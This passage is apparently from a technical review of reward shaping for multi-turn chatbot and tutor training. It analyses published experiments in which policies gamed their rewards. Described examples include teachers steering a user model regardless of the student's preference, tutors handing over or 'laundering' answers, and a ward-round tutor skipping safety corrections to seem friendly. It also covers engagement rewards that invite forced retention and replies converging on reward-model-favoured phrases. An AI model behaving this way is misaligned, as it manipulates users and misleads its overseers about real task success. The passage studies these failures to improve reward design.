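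Three of the six rewards have the same expected value if the user model is exactly Bayesian. If the belief b is correct, the true type u* is u with probability b(u), so the expected value of log b(u*) is Σ b(u) log b(u), which is −H(b). The expected rise in log accuracy over an exchange therefore equals both the expected fall in entropy and the expected information gain. So with a perfect user model, it wouldn't matter on average whether the reward used the user's true type. Any difference in what a policy learns from these three rewards has to come from errors in the user model, noise in individual rewards, or chance differences between training runs.

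### Recommending exercise

The clearest result comes from Exercise Recommendation, a task the researchers designed. The chatbot acts as a health adviser, questioning a simulated user for several exchanges and then recommending one fitness strategy. Each user has a predefined profile that determines the right strategy, and the terminal reward depends on whether the chatbot chose it.

Wan and colleagues report that the model recommended the right strategy 54 percent of the time before reinforcement learning and 68.5 percent after training on the terminal reward alone. Adding differential accuracy, the best-performing CURIO reward, raised this to 87.5 percent and cut wrong recommendations by about three fifths compared with the terminal reward alone. Differential entropy, a CURIO reward that does not use the user's true type, reached about 84 percent.

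These figures are good evidence that the extra reward helped and that the policy wasn't gaming it, because the success rate is separate from that reward. A policy that had learned to score well with the user model at the expense of its task would have recommended the wrong strategy more often.

The experiments are weaker evidence about why the differential rewards helped. Wan and colleagues suggest that potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged and make it easier to learn. But without a deduction at the end of the conversation, their differential rewards also add a bonus for a well-informed user model. In this task, a chatbot that has identified the user is also well placed to recommend the right strategy, so the bonus and the terminal reward favour the same behaviour. Easier learning and a changed objective would therefore both raise the success rate. Setting the final potential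 to zero and training again would help to separate the two effects.

The researchers also found that the policy trained on the terminal reward alone did worse with users not seen in training. They think it had memorised links between superficial details and strategies, while the CURIO policies had learned to ask questions that distinguish user types. This is plausible, since rewarding a policy for learning about users encourages it to ask such questions.

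### Teaching students with different preferences

In the second task, personalisation helps but is only part of the aim. The Education Dialogue dataset, which Shani and colleagues built for their work on comparing whole conversations, simulates a teacher explaining a topic to a student who has a preferred way of learning, such as story-telling or hands-on activities.

Wan and colleagues used Gemini, Google's language model, to compare pairs of conversations from two differently trained teachers, separately rating how well each teacher adapted to the student's true preference and the overall quality of the conversation. All the grounded rewards improved personalisation significantly, but results on quality were mixed. Wan and colleagues conclude that the potential-based rewards harmed quality less than the others, and that differential log accuracy was rated significantly above the baseline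 and every other intrinsic reward.

The baseline in these comparisons was trained on a terminal reward that ignored the student's type. It settled on a style called "role-playing video", which the reward model scored highly but none of the students preferred. No choice of potential would have fixed this, because the error was in the terminal reward. It also makes the wins on personalisation less impressive, since a teacher that paid any attention to what the student asked for should beat one that offers every student the same unwanted style.

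If the terminal reward does not depend on the student's type, then shaping that preserved the objective would give the policy no lasting reason to adapt to the student. The improvement in personalisation therefore probably came from the leftover bonus, which rewards the policy when the user model has identified the student correctly. The CURIO rewards seem to have helped by changing the objective in a direction the researchers wanted.

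### What differencing explains, and what the logarithm does

Conversations became longer under the accuracy reward than under differential log accuracy. This is expected from the arithmetic, since the teacher receives the accuracy reward for idle exchanges.

As an experiment on potential-based shaping, though, the comparison is flawed because it changes two things at once. Differential log accuracy involves both a logarithm and a difference. Comparing accuracy with differential accuracy, or log accuracy with differential log accuracy, would isolate the effect of differencing.

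The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the shorter conversations, but the algebra makes it reasonable to credit differencing rather than the logarithm. Taking logarithms alone wouldn't remove the incentive to continue. A level reward of log b′(u*) − log(1/2), which measures log accuracy above chance, would give 0.59 for every idle exchange at an accuracy of 0.9, more than the plain version's 0.4. Taking differences reduces the reward for an idle exchange to zero, with or without the logarithm. A run with differential accuracy would be the proper check.

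On quality, however, the teacher trained on accuracy won 40.5 percent of its comparisons with the baseline in the first version of the paper, and the teacher trained on differential accuracy won 40.25 percent. The two rewards differ only in the differencing, which had almost no effect on quality. Both teachers lost to the baseline, and only the teacher trained on differential log accuracy beat it.

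The rates are multiples of a quarter of a percentage point, which suggests that each comes from about 400 comparisons. If so, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, and a gap between two rewards would have to be about 7 points to rule out chance in the choice of conversations. That noise could hide a small benefit from differencing, but a large benefit would be visible unless differences between the training runs happened to cancel it.

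It is unclear why the logarithm would improve quality. The slope of log p is 1/p, which is never below 1, so every change in the user model's probability counts for at least as much as it did without the logarithm. The improvement therefore can't be explained by a weaker shaping term that left the terminal reward with more influence. Perhaps the heavy penalty for confident mistakes discouraged the teacher from committing to a style too early, or perhaps that reward's training run was lucky. Training with each reward several times, using different random seeds, would show whether it was luck.

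Information gain isn't potential-based, and an erratic user model could make it very easy to exploit, but rewarding it also improved personalisation, as did rewarding plain accuracy. A reward can therefore improve personalisation without the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides, so better personalisation isn't evidence that the guarantee caused the improvement. These results are consistent with the theorem, which shows only that a reward without the guarantee goes wrong in some environments.

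### Controlling behaviour

The ungrounded entropy rewards produced a more worrying failure. Teachers trained on them did very well with students of one type and badly with students of the other. In one case, the teacher kept insisting on hands-on activities after the student had said they preferred story-telling. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". They think the policy had learned to make the user model classify the student as one particular type, whatever the student's actual preference.

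The entropy reward encourages this because a teacher can reduce the user model's uncertainty without finding out what the student likes. The teacher only has to talk about hands-on activities until the student goes along with it and the transcript looks like a conversation with a hands-on learner.

Students of both types go along with a teacher who insists, so an exact Bayesian user model would not treat a student's agreement as evidence of their type. A language model given the transcript may not make that correction, and may instead infer from all the talk about hands-on activities that the student likes them.

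A potential-based form doesn't prevent this by itself. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose there are equally many story-telling and hands-on students. If the teacher asks about preferences, the user model ends up assigning a probability of 0.9 to the student's true type. If the teacher steers students toward hands-on, the model ends up assigning 0.95 to hands-on for every student. The table gives the total shaping reward for a conversation, using the researchers' weight of 9 and no deduction at the end.

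| Reward | Asking | Steering a hands-on student | Steering a story-telling student | Steering, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential entropy | 3.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Differential accuracy | 3.6 | 4.1 | −4.1 | 0 |
| Differential log accuracy | 5.3 | 5.8 | −20.7 | −7.5 |

Under differential entropy, steering earns about 1.1 more than asking. If the terminal reward runs from 0 to 1, that is more than the difference between the best lesson and the worst. Both grounded rewards make steering a poor choice, because the teacher loses at least as much on the other students as it gains on those who happen to like hands-on activities, and far more with the logarithm.

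Setting the final potential to zero would remove the reward for steering, provided that training ran long enough for the policy to learn about the resulting deduction. But the teacher would still need a reward for adapting to the student. If the terminal reward does not depend on the student's type, as in the baseline, removing the bonus makes the policy return to the role-playing videos.

Differential entropy did well at recommending exercise, coming within a few points of the best grounded reward, probably because of the terminal reward. A health adviser that steers the user model to a wrong belief and then acts on it recommends the wrong strategy and loses the terminal reward. In the teaching task, the terminal reward doesn't depend on the student's type, so the teacher loses nothing by ignoring the student's preference. It may also be harder to steer a user whose profile determines their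 answers than one who is asked how they like to learn. An ungrounded reward can therefore be tolerable when the terminal reward depends on the user's true type, and risky when it doesn't.

However, grounding requires the user's true type, which a researcher knows only because the simulation assigned it. A company talking to real customers has no such label. It could ask customers about their preferences afterwards, but then it would be training on answers that the chatbot may have influenced.

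Even a grounded reward measures only whether the conversation reveals the user's type, so a teacher could earn it by asking the student directly and then ignoring the answer. The judgments of personalisation suggest that the CURIO teachers did use what they learned, but the reward didn't require them to.

### Paying for the user's willingness to continue

CURIO works with a fixed list of user types. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026) object in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* that real preferences are often vague, continuous or changing, so no list will cover them. They reward their chatbot after each reply according to how willing the simulated user is to keep talking, without requiring it to identify the user.

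The researchers, from the games company Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, trained the simulated user on conversations between real players and characters in a popular online game. They started from 3.4 million dialogues by 250,000 players, averaging 8.4 turns each. In each training example, the model saw two dialogues by one player and learned to continue a third in the same style. It also learned to begin each response with a marker for continuing or ending the conversation.

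That marker supplies the reward. After each of the chatbot's replies, the simulated user assigns a probability P to terminating. The reward is

r = 1 − min(2αP, 1)

where α is a measure of strictness that starts at 1. A reply that leaves no chance of termination earns 1. A reply that makes termination at least as likely as not earns nothing, and the conversation ends. The strictness then rises during training, by a fixed amount λ every ten steps. If λ were 0.1, for example, α would reach 2 at step 100. A reply with P = 0.1, which earned 0.8 at the start, would then earn 0.6, and the reward would fall to zero at P = 0.25 instead of 0.5.

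This is a level reward. It is never negative, so if a trainer added it up over a conversation, further exchanges could raise the total but never lower it. Peng and colleagues warn that chatbots may prolong a dialogue through meaningless repeated questions, forced retention or directive responses, without improving its content.

However, their training algorithm averages rewards instead of adding them up. At each turn, the policy produces several candidate replies, and the algorithm explores a few possible continuations of each. A candidate's score is a weighted average of its own reward and the average reward at the ends of those continuations, so it can't exceed 1 however long the conversation lasts. GRPO then compares candidates only with others at the same turn, so a long conversation doesn't outrank a short one just by containing more rewards.

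The limited lookahead also reduces computation. Branching every conversation into eight at each of ten turns would produce over a billion dialogues. Peng and colleagues look further ahead early in a conversation than near its end. The number of exchanges they look ahead is γ′ ln(L − i + 1), rounded, where L is the maximum length, i is the current turn and γ′ is a constant unrelated to the discount factor. With γ′ = 1, a maximum of ten turns, eight candidates per turn and two continuations at each branching, the lookahead is two exchanges in the first six turns, one in the next three and none in the last, which gives 336 simulated exchanges in total.

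The algorithm still favours replies that keep the user talking at every turn, because a continuation in which the user leaves scores zero. In CURIO, longer conversations were a side effect of a reward meant for something else. Here continuation is itself the objective. There is no separate terminal reward for the shaping to distort, so potential-based shaping would have no distortion to correct.

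Whether conversation length is a good objective depends on why people leave. Players may end a conversation because they are bored, because they have found out what they wanted to know, or because their character has just come under attack. The simulated user learns from when real dialogues stopped, without direct access to the reason. A chatbot that answers a question well in one reply may therefore receive less reward than one that spreads the answer over five. That may be harmless for a game character, since conversation is part of the entertainment, but it would be a problem at a help desk.

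The rising strictness, α, is meant to push the chatbot towards better conversation, but from the formulas it seems to have less effect than one would expect. As long as no reward has reached zero, a higher α multiplies the differences between the candidates' rewards by a constant. GRPO divides those differences by their standard deviation, which grows by the same factor, so α cancels and the advantages don't change. Strictness matters only if it drives a reward to zero and ends a conversation sooner, or if it makes the simulated user quicker to leave, which may happen because the algorithm appends each termination probability to the transcript that the user reads.

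For the same reason, adjusting the strictness can't correct a blind spot in the simulated user. Suppose that ending every reply with a question lowers P, because players in the training data usually answered when a character asked them something. A reply that ends with a question then has a lower P, and so a higher reward, than one that doesn't, at any value of α. A real player might find the questions tiresome by the tenth turn, but the simulated user's parameters are frozen during this training, so it can't adapt to the chatbot's new habits.

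Peng and colleagues evaluated interaction length, coherence and user satisfaction on the game data and two other dialogue collections, one Chinese and one English. They report that their method outperformed earlier ones at personalisation and long interactions after only 100 training steps. The training rewarded something close to length, so longer interactions show that it worked as designed but are not evidence of quality. The measures of coherence and satisfaction are more relevant to the worry about forced retention, though ideally they would come from people who were free to leave. Some companies have tested rewards for engagement on real users, and those results belong in the discussion of deployed chatbots.

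### Long replies and long conversations

Growing length doesn't prove that a shaping term is the cause, because a reward model may score long replies too highly even in single-turn tasks with no per-turn reward. A longer reply has room to mention more of what the chatbot knows about the user, and a reward model can score it as more personal even if the extra mentions add nothing.

The standard reward model gives each reply a single score. A longer reply can mention more of what is known about the user, and the model may rate it as more personal even if the extra mentions add nothing. The alternative reward model writes a critique and scores several aspects of the reply separately. The policy then revises its reply using the critique and learns from both versions.

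### What a simulated user leaves out

The researcher knows the right answer in a simulation, which makes controlling behaviour easier to identify than in conversations with real students, whose preferences are uncertain and may be mixed. This certainty also limits how far the results apply to real students.

CURIO assumes that a user's type never changes during the conversation. If the chatbot, acting as a teacher, pushes hands-on activities on a simulated student who prefers story-telling, the error is detectable because the student's label stays the same. A real student might be persuaded to prefer hands-on activities. If a company then checked the chatbot's guess against the preference the student reported at the end, it would count a successful manipulation as an accurate guess. A grounded reward protects against steering only if the label was fixed before the chatbot could affect it.

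Simulated users also don't penalise a chatbot for asking too many questions unless someone has built in a penalty, whereas a person faced with six opening questions about preferences may give up after three. Peng and colleagues do allow their simulated users to leave, and they model this behaviour on real conversations. But those conversations were with chatbots that hadn't yet been trained to prevent people from leaving, so the simulated user is least reliable in the very situations that this training leads to.

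Using a model as the judge raises a related problem. Gemini could assess from a transcript whether a lesson used stories for a student who liked them, but not whether the student had learned anything, because the student was a language model imitating what students say. It also couldn't assess whether matching a student's preferred style was good teaching. If the judge and the reward model are biased towards the same style, both scores can rise with no benefit to anyone. The researchers discovered the "role-playing video" teacher because they could compare the styles the reward model scored highly with a list of the styles students wanted.

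## Experiments on tutoring with simulated students

A tutor can raise a student's score by supplying the answer, without teaching anything. In the experiments of Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the simulated student was tested on the problem it had just discussed, with the whole conversation still in view. If the tutor had written "the original price was 100", the student only had to copy the number. This is solution handover, which means giving the student the answer outright or leaving only trivial work. Many papers call it answer leakage.

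The reward for a correct answer comes only at the end of the conversation and involves no shaping. It measures the wrong thing, as did the reward that led Wan and colleagues' teacher to offer every student a role-playing video. This kind of mistake is unusually easy to study in tutoring, because a judge can read the transcript and see whether the tutor gave the answer away.

### Putting a price on handover

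Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues kept their test and subtracted a penalty for bad teaching. Their tutor, which later papers call TutorRL, receives the reward

r = s − λ(1 − a)

Here s is the fraction of the student's final answers that are correct, λ is the weight of the penalty, and a is 1 if every judge accepts the dialogue and 0 otherwise. During training, one language model acts as all the judges, giving two verdicts on handover and two on helpfulness.

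Suppose that telling the student the answer always leads to a correct solution, while good guidance does so 60 percent of the time. If the judges always detect telling, its reward is 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty weight, and the reward for guidance is 0.6. Guidance then has the higher reward once λ exceeds 0.4. If the judges detect telling only half the time, λ has to exceed 0.8. On a harder problem, where guidance works 10 percent of the time, the thresholds are 0.9 and 1.8. The balance that a given weight strikes therefore varies by problem, and telling has the largest advantage over guidance where the student needs the most help.

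The table gives the results on 500 problems the tutor had not seen in training. A different language model from the one used in training judged whether the tutor had revealed the solution.

| Penalty weight λ | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Dialogues with handover |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
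| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Setting the weight λ to 0.5 removed most of the handover and lowered the student's success by only 5.3 points. The tutor could evidently do nearly as well by guiding, even on a test that favoured telling. The trade-off was uneven at higher weights, where raising λ from 0.75 to 1.0 increased handover and 1.25 did better than 1.0 on both measures. Each weight has only one result, so chance differences between training runs could explain this unevenness.

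The penalty also has no effect when the judges reject all eight dialogues about a problem. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, and subtracting λ from every score lowers that average by λ too. The advantages then depend only on how often the student was right, so training reinforces the most effective handover in the group. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a stricter version that avoids this by giving every rejected dialogue −λ, whatever the student's score. With λ at 1.0, handover was 5.3 percent, but the student's success rose by only 12.6 points. When the tutor could reason privately before each reply, the rise was 20.5 points and handover was 6.9 percent.

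Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also removed the student's success from the reward, leaving only the judges' verdicts. Handover fell to 3.4 percent, but the student improved by 7.6 points, less than with the untrained tutor. A tutor can obey a rule against giving answers by not helping much, so the reward needs some measure of learning. They acknowledge that their measure is rough, and that a better one would test later whether the student could transfer what it had learned.

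### Testing the student on a different problem

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) changed the test in *The Assistance Dilemma*. Macina had also worked on TutorRL. The title is a term from research on learning for the problem of giving students enough help that they don't get stuck, but not so much that the tutor does the work. The researchers trained models with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters using a method they call Eduardo.

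After the dialogue, the student attempts an unseen variant of the problem. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the variants by changing the numbers or the story while keeping the method the same. For instance, one student discusses the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53, and then has to find the sum for 34,034, which is 50, so copying the first answer would earn nothing.

During the test, Eduardo also replaces each of the tutor's replies with the word "hidden" in brackets, so the student can consult only what it wrote itself. A tutor can therefore raise the score only by getting the student to write down reasoning that the student can reuse.

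The reward is the student's normalised gain. Let p be the student's chance of solving the variant before the dialogue and q its chance afterwards, each estimated from 16 attempts. If q is greater than p, the gain is

(q − p) / (1 − p)

and otherwise it is q − p. Raising the chance from 0.25 to 0.55 gives a gain of 0.4, and so does raising it from 0.75 to 0.85. The tutor can't influence p, because the trainer measures it before any dialogue takes place.

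The last parts of the reward are two pass-or-fail gates. A language-model judge checks that everything the tutor stated was correct and that the tutor did not give away the solution. A tutor fails the second gate if it gives the final answer, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves only arithmetic. It fails even if it phrases the step as a question. A dialogue that fails either gate earns −0.2, regardless of the student's score.

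These gates resemble the strict version of TutorRL's penalty, but the new test makes them easier to enforce. Under TutorRL's test, a tutor whose handover the judges missed received the highest possible reward for the student's success. Under Eduardo's test, an undetected handover receives about the same reward as honest teaching, so training creates little incentive to find handovers that the judges miss.

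The test still has loopholes. During development, Macina and colleagues observed "answer-echo laundering", in which the tutor states the answer and asks the student to repeat it. The mask doesn't hide the repetition because it is in the student's own words. They also found stretches of empty conversation in which the student improved unaided and the tutor got credit for the improvement. The correctness gate in the final version also fails a tutor that dictates sentences for the student to repeat or never engages with the problem.

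A further rule reduces positive gains when the tutor writes more than 150 tokens in a reply or reasons privately for more than 512 tokens. A reply of 300 tokens counts for half. Macina and colleagues average this discount over tokens, because averaging over replies would let a tutor offset a long lecture with short filler. A tutor that gave one lecture of 300 tokens and five replies of 10 tokens would keep 92 percent of the gain if the discount were averaged over replies, but keeps 57 percent when it is averaged over tokens.

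### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts mattered, Macina and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model four times, once with the full recipe and three times with one part missing. They tested all four tutors on the same 494 problems, using the unseen variants and the mask each time. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the teaching from 1 to 5. In a separate test, a reward model for teaching quality compared single replies by the tutor with human teachers' replies from MathDial, a collection of tutoring dialogues.

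| Training | Simulated gain | Handover | Teaching rating | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 3.66 | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 2.80 | 65% |
| Without the unseen variant | 0.23 | 47% | 2.72 | 56% |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 3.18 | 65% |

The gains are nearly the same, but handover and teaching quality differ widely. A developer who looked only at the reward would have had no reason to prefer the full recipe. The student seems to gain about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it.

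Macina and colleagues conclude that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned." Reinforcement learning makes a reply less likely only if its dialogue scores below the average for its group. If dialogues with and without handover both earn 0.24 on average, training favors neither, and the tutor keeps any habit of telling it already had. With the gates, handover earns −0.2 instead of 0.24, so training makes it less likely. The unseen variant and the mask remove most of the benefit of telling, but neither penalizes it.

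This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Equal averages across four tutors don't show that telling and guiding earned the same for any one tutor. A better test would compare the gains from dialogues with and without handover in the run that had no gates.

It is also unclear whether the tutor trained without gates learned to hand over solutions during training or already tended to do so. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model handed over the solution in 17 percent of dialogues, but 70 percent of its replies were empty because its private reasoning had used up the space, and an empty reply can't reveal a solution. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model from the same family left about 20 percent of its replies empty and handed over the solution in 23 percent of dialogues. Training without the gates may therefore have increased handover as well as failing to remove it. Perhaps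 handing over the solution required less private reasoning, which lowers the reward when it runs long. The tutor without gates used 398 reasoning tokens per reply, compared with 544 under the full recipe.

Handover was also higher without the unseen variant, when the student faced the tutored problem again, even though the gates were still in place. An answer that the tutor had coaxed the student into writing down was now useful, so the reward for learning encouraged the handover that the penalty discouraged, as in TutorRL.

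The 13 percent handover rate for training without masking is too low, because 27 percent of the tutor's replies in that version were empty and 40 percent of the dialogues broke off at the length limit. The figure therefore does not show that masking encourages handover. The experiment without gates removed both gates at once, so it can't separate the effect of the rule against handover from that of the requirement to be correct.

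Macina and colleagues used one random seed, one model size and one saved model for each version. The 95 percent intervals for handover are far apart, at 27 to 35 percent for the full recipe and 57 to 65 percent without gates. These intervals account only for the choice of test problems, so they don't show how much the results might vary between training runs.

After training with the full recipe, the tutors with 4, 9 and 14 billion parameters gave away the solution in 31, 25 and 32 percent of dialogues, respectively, compared with 5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training greatly reduced the rate only for the 14-billion-parameter tutor, which had given away the solution in 98 percent of dialogues before training. The rate for the 27-billion-parameter tutor was 9 percent both before and after training.

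These rates are not directly comparable with those in the TutorRL table. Macina and colleagues found handover in 83 percent of dialogues with TutorRL and 93 percent with the untrained model it started from. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had reported 29.3 percent for the same untrained model. The two groups used different judges and ran the dialogues differently, so the rates are mainly useful for comparing models within one paper.

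### No more independent work

The reward does not specify any teaching technique, so changes in technique show what it encourages. Macina and colleagues had their 27-billion-parameter tutor take over at 100 points in real tutoring sessions, with another language model as the student, and classified its moves. Requests to justify an answer rose from 9.0 to 21.8 percent of moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2 to 41.4 percent. Moves that supplied answers fell from 15.5 to 2.2 percent. These changes fit a test that counts only the student's own writing.

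The tutor stopped assigning independent work. Good tutors gradually withdraw their help so that students learn to manage alone, but the benefit may come several problems later. Each training dialogue covers one problem and ends with a test on a close variant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that letting a student struggle alone lowers the student's score on this test by 0.02 and raises it on each of the next three problems by 0.05. The student gains 0.13 overall, but the tutor's reward falls by 0.02 because it counts only the first test.

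Macina and colleagues attribute the decline in independent work to the short horizon. But by their own argument about handover, training should not remove a move just because it earns no reward. Encouragement, which the reward neither favors nor penalizes, rose from 1.7 to 2.0 percent of moves. Independent work must therefore have lowered the reward within the dialogue, or the growing number of questions crowded it out. A training run with several problems per dialogue would show whether a longer horizon brings independent work back.

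The dialogues also grew longer. On the test problems, the 27-billion-parameter tutor went from 7.1 replies per dialogue to 9.5, out of a maximum of 11. It ended 82 percent of dialogues itself before training and only 53 percent afterwards, with the rest running to the limit. Eduardo has no per-turn reward, so a shaping term can't be the cause. The discount for length applies to tokens within each reply, so an additional short exchange is not penalized, and every exchange gives the student another chance to write something useful for the test. Whether the extra exchanges are padding or patient teaching depends on what the student gains from them, and the reward does not account for the student's time.

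The results of both projects depend on the same simulated student, a frozen language model. It does not get bored or forget overnight, and it "learns" only by having more useful text to read. Macina and colleagues did not instruct it to act confused, so its errors are real, but they are the errors of a language model rather than a child. *StudentSim* (2026) criticises this line of work in general for taking rewards from simulators not trained on real students' behaviour. A tutor could also become specialised in the weaknesses of one simulated student. Eduardo's good results with a different student model suggest that this did not happen much, but neither project has tested its tutors on people.

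### Spoilers and agreeableness on a ward round

The same problem appears outside mathematics. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor for simulated ward rounds, in which a doctor guides a group of medical students towards a diagnosis. Their early exploratory runs used general rewards for educational quality, and two of these rewards went wrong.

When the reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis too early, and the students reached it without weighing the evidence. This is the same solution handover that occurred with a single student.

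When the reward emphasised friendliness or a pleasant tone, the tutor became too agreeable and sometimes softened or skipped a correction after a student had made a dangerous medical inference. In mathematics, a tutor that lets a mistake stand usually loses reward when the student fails the test, but a reward for tone does not penalise the missed correction. The account of both behaviours is qualitative, so it shows that they occurred but not how often.

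He and colleagues dealt with the spoilers differently from Macina and colleagues. They scored the tutor's replies against a rubric that gives no credit for reaching the diagnosis, rather than designing a better test of what the students had learned. The criteria are an open question addressed to the whole group, an accurate analysis of each student's thinking, and correct and safe medicine. A critical failure, such as unsafe advice, overrides these criteria and results in a score of −15. Critical failures occurred in 8 to 12 percent of attempts early in training and in fewer than 2 percent later.

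They also trained a version without the veto. On one set of cases, its score for professionalism and safety fell from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10, while its score for teaching strategy barely changed, from 8.33 to 8.30. As with Eduardo's simulated gain, a developer watching the most natural measure, here teaching strategy, would have missed the problem.

He and colleagues also planted a mistake in the instructions of one simulated student in a group of four. In 88.5 percent of trials, the tutor got the student to admit and correct the mistake in its next turn. This is evidence that the final model is not excessively agreeable, although a simulated student may back down more readily than a person would.

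### Rewards for progress at each turn

TutorRL and Eduardo give a reward only after the dialogue ends. So do *PEARL* (2026), where a judge scores the finished dialogue on several qualities, and *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026), where a judge awards one point for each of five qualities, such as stimulating curiosity.

*StudentSim* describes a 2025 method by Scarlatos and colleagues that scores individual replies. They used a model of the student's knowledge to predict whether the student would answer correctly after each candidate reply. They combined this prediction with a judge's score and trained the tutor to prefer the higher-scoring candidates. Because all the candidates follow the same conversation, it makes no difference whether the score uses the predicted chance of success or the rise in that chance. The prediction could still favour replies that give away the answer, if the model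 predicts that a student who has just seen the answer will get it right.

In *Beyond Direct Answering*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) come closer to a per-turn progress reward. They trained a tutor to answer children's science questions by asking questions in return. One part of the reward uses Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of mental demand from remembering to creating. This part equals the level of the tutor's reply minus the level of the child's preceding message, divided by 5. Another part rewards features that tend to keep children talking, such as analogies and rhetorical questions. A third, optional part penalises the tutor for using scientific keywords that the child has not just used.

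The first part resembles a differential reward but isn't a difference of potentials, because it leaves out any drop in level between the tutor's reply and the child's next message. If the child asks a level 1 question and the tutor replies at level 5, the tutor earns 0.8. If the child's next message is at level 1 again, the tutor can earn another 0.8 for the same move. Over ten such exchanges, the tutor would earn 8, although the child had not progressed at all.

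Wang and colleagues avoided that problem, perhaps unintentionally, because GRPO compared alternative continuations of the same prompt. The child's level was the same for every candidate, so subtracting it did not affect the comparison. The reward therefore favored replies at the highest possible level on the scale, whether or not the child could follow them.

They report no gaming. On 30 test questions, they counted a dialogue as successful if the simulated child stated the target concept within four rounds and the tutor never used a keyword. Success rose from 50 percent after supervised training to 63.3 percent with the first two rewards, and the share of dialogues with keyword leakage fell from 26.7 to 13.3 percent. These results are reassuring because a tutor that aimed too high would probably have failed this test. But their measure of progress compares each tutor reply with the child's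 next message, so it would not detect a tutor that opened every lesson with the same "Imagine…" because that phrase earned reward.

Adding the keyword penalty made the results worse, with success at 43.3 percent and leakage at 23.3 percent. Wang and colleagues think that the penalty suppressed scientific vocabulary the tutor needed for giving hints, and that it conflicted with the reward for lively language. Another possible cause is that the tutor could freely use a keyword the child had just said during training, while the definition of success used in testing counts any keyword. But the difference in leakage is only four dialogues versus seven, so it may well be due to chance, and the same penalty weight could have helped in a larger test.

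Scoring steps separately can fail even without reinforcement learning. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) had a language model plan sequences of five learning activities. Their metric scored each decision against a description of the learner and averaged the scores. The description never changed, as if the learner made no progress, so the choice that scored highest for the first activity also scored highest for the other four.

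The researchers fine-tuned a model on corrected versions of its weakest plans, and it learned to repeat the single best choice in every case. The metric rose from 0.05 to 0.42, while the average rating by 31 trained educators, who did not know which plans were which, fell from 4.46 to 3.03. This shows that a lesson can be bad even when each step is scored sensibly. The experiment used supervised training on examples, so it does not measure how fast reinforcement learning would lead to the same repetition.

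### Why potential-based shaping would not help

The student with the shop problem started with a 0.10 chance of success and reached 0.75 after five guiding replies. A tutor that states the answer in its first reply raises the chance to 1.00. With only the terminal reward, stating the answer therefore scores higher than guiding the student, 1.00 compared with 0.75.

If the trainer now adds a differential reward equal to the change in the student's chance, the tutor that tells receives an extra 0.90 in the first exchange, and the tutor that guides receives an extra 0.65 spread over five. Without a deduction at the end, the totals are 1.90 and 1.40, which doubles the advantage of telling from 0.25 to 0.50. If the trainer sets the final potential to zero, shaping subtracts 0.10 from each tutor's original reward, leaving 0.90 and 0.65, and the advantage stays at 0.25.

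*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves the same result for potentials that depend on the whole history of an interaction, so a more detailed record of the student's progress would not help either. Correct shaping might even help the tutor learn sooner that telling the student the answer earns the most reward.

Most of the gaming in these experiments results from what the terminal reward measures or omits. Examples are handover in TutorRL, early diagnoses on the ward round and the disappearance of independent work. The remedies that worked changed the test or penalised the unwanted behaviour, and a developer would need them with or without shaping.

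The overly friendly ward-round tutor is harder to classify because the right remedy depends on why He and colleagues rewarded friendliness. If they did so only to help students learn, a potential-based version of the reward would have removed the incentive to sacrifice safety for friendliness. If they wanted a friendly tutor for its own sake, they needed something like the veto to put safety first.

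## Experiments in which replies converge on rewarded phrases

The rewards for the tutors failed because their tests counted copying as learning. A reward model can also fail by giving slightly higher scores to replies that begin with a particular word, such as "Okay". One such reply is unobjectionable, but training can amplify the difference until the chatbot begins most of its replies with that word.

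### How a small bonus spreads

Suppose a reward model scores replies that open with "Okay" 0.1 points higher than otherwise equal replies. If the untrained policy opens 1 percent of its replies this way, a batch of 512 will contain about five of them, which is enough for training to start reinforcing the word.

In a later group of 16 replies to the same message, four open with "Okay". The 0.1 bonus raises the group's mean by 0.025, giving those four replies an advantage of +0.075 and the other twelve −0.025. When twelve of the sixteen open with "Okay", the advantages are +0.025 and −0.075. Training still favors the word, and stops doing so only when all sixteen replies open with it, because the bonus then gives no reply an advantage over the others. These figures leave out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. With that division, a bonus of 0.001 would have the same effect as one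 of 0.1 if the replies were equal in every other respect.

A rewarded word also spreads to other conversations because the same parameters produce every reply. A stock opening is especially likely to spread, since it fits almost any message.

Reward models can favour replies that contain a particular word. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) compared pairs of replies that were alike except that one contained the keyword "AI". The reward model scored replies with the keyword 5.84 on average and those without it 5.23, and it favoured the reply with the keyword in 76.9 percent of pairs. Three reward models designed to be more robust also favoured the keyword, one of them in 96.8 percent of pairs. The paper attributes the preference to a correlation in the training data, where the keyword tended to occur in better replies. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model can also overrate the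 style of a particular family of language models, which pushes training towards familiar phrasing.

### Why the hundredth use costs nothing

Let p be the share of replies that contain the phrase, δ the bonus for it, and s the average score without it. The policy's average score is then

s + δp

which rises in a straight line until p reaches 1. Someone who uses the chatbot every day might like the phrase occasionally and tire of it when it is everywhere. We could write that person's satisfaction as s + δp − cp², where c measures how tiresome repetition is. With δ at 0.1 and c at 0.25, the best share is 20 percent.

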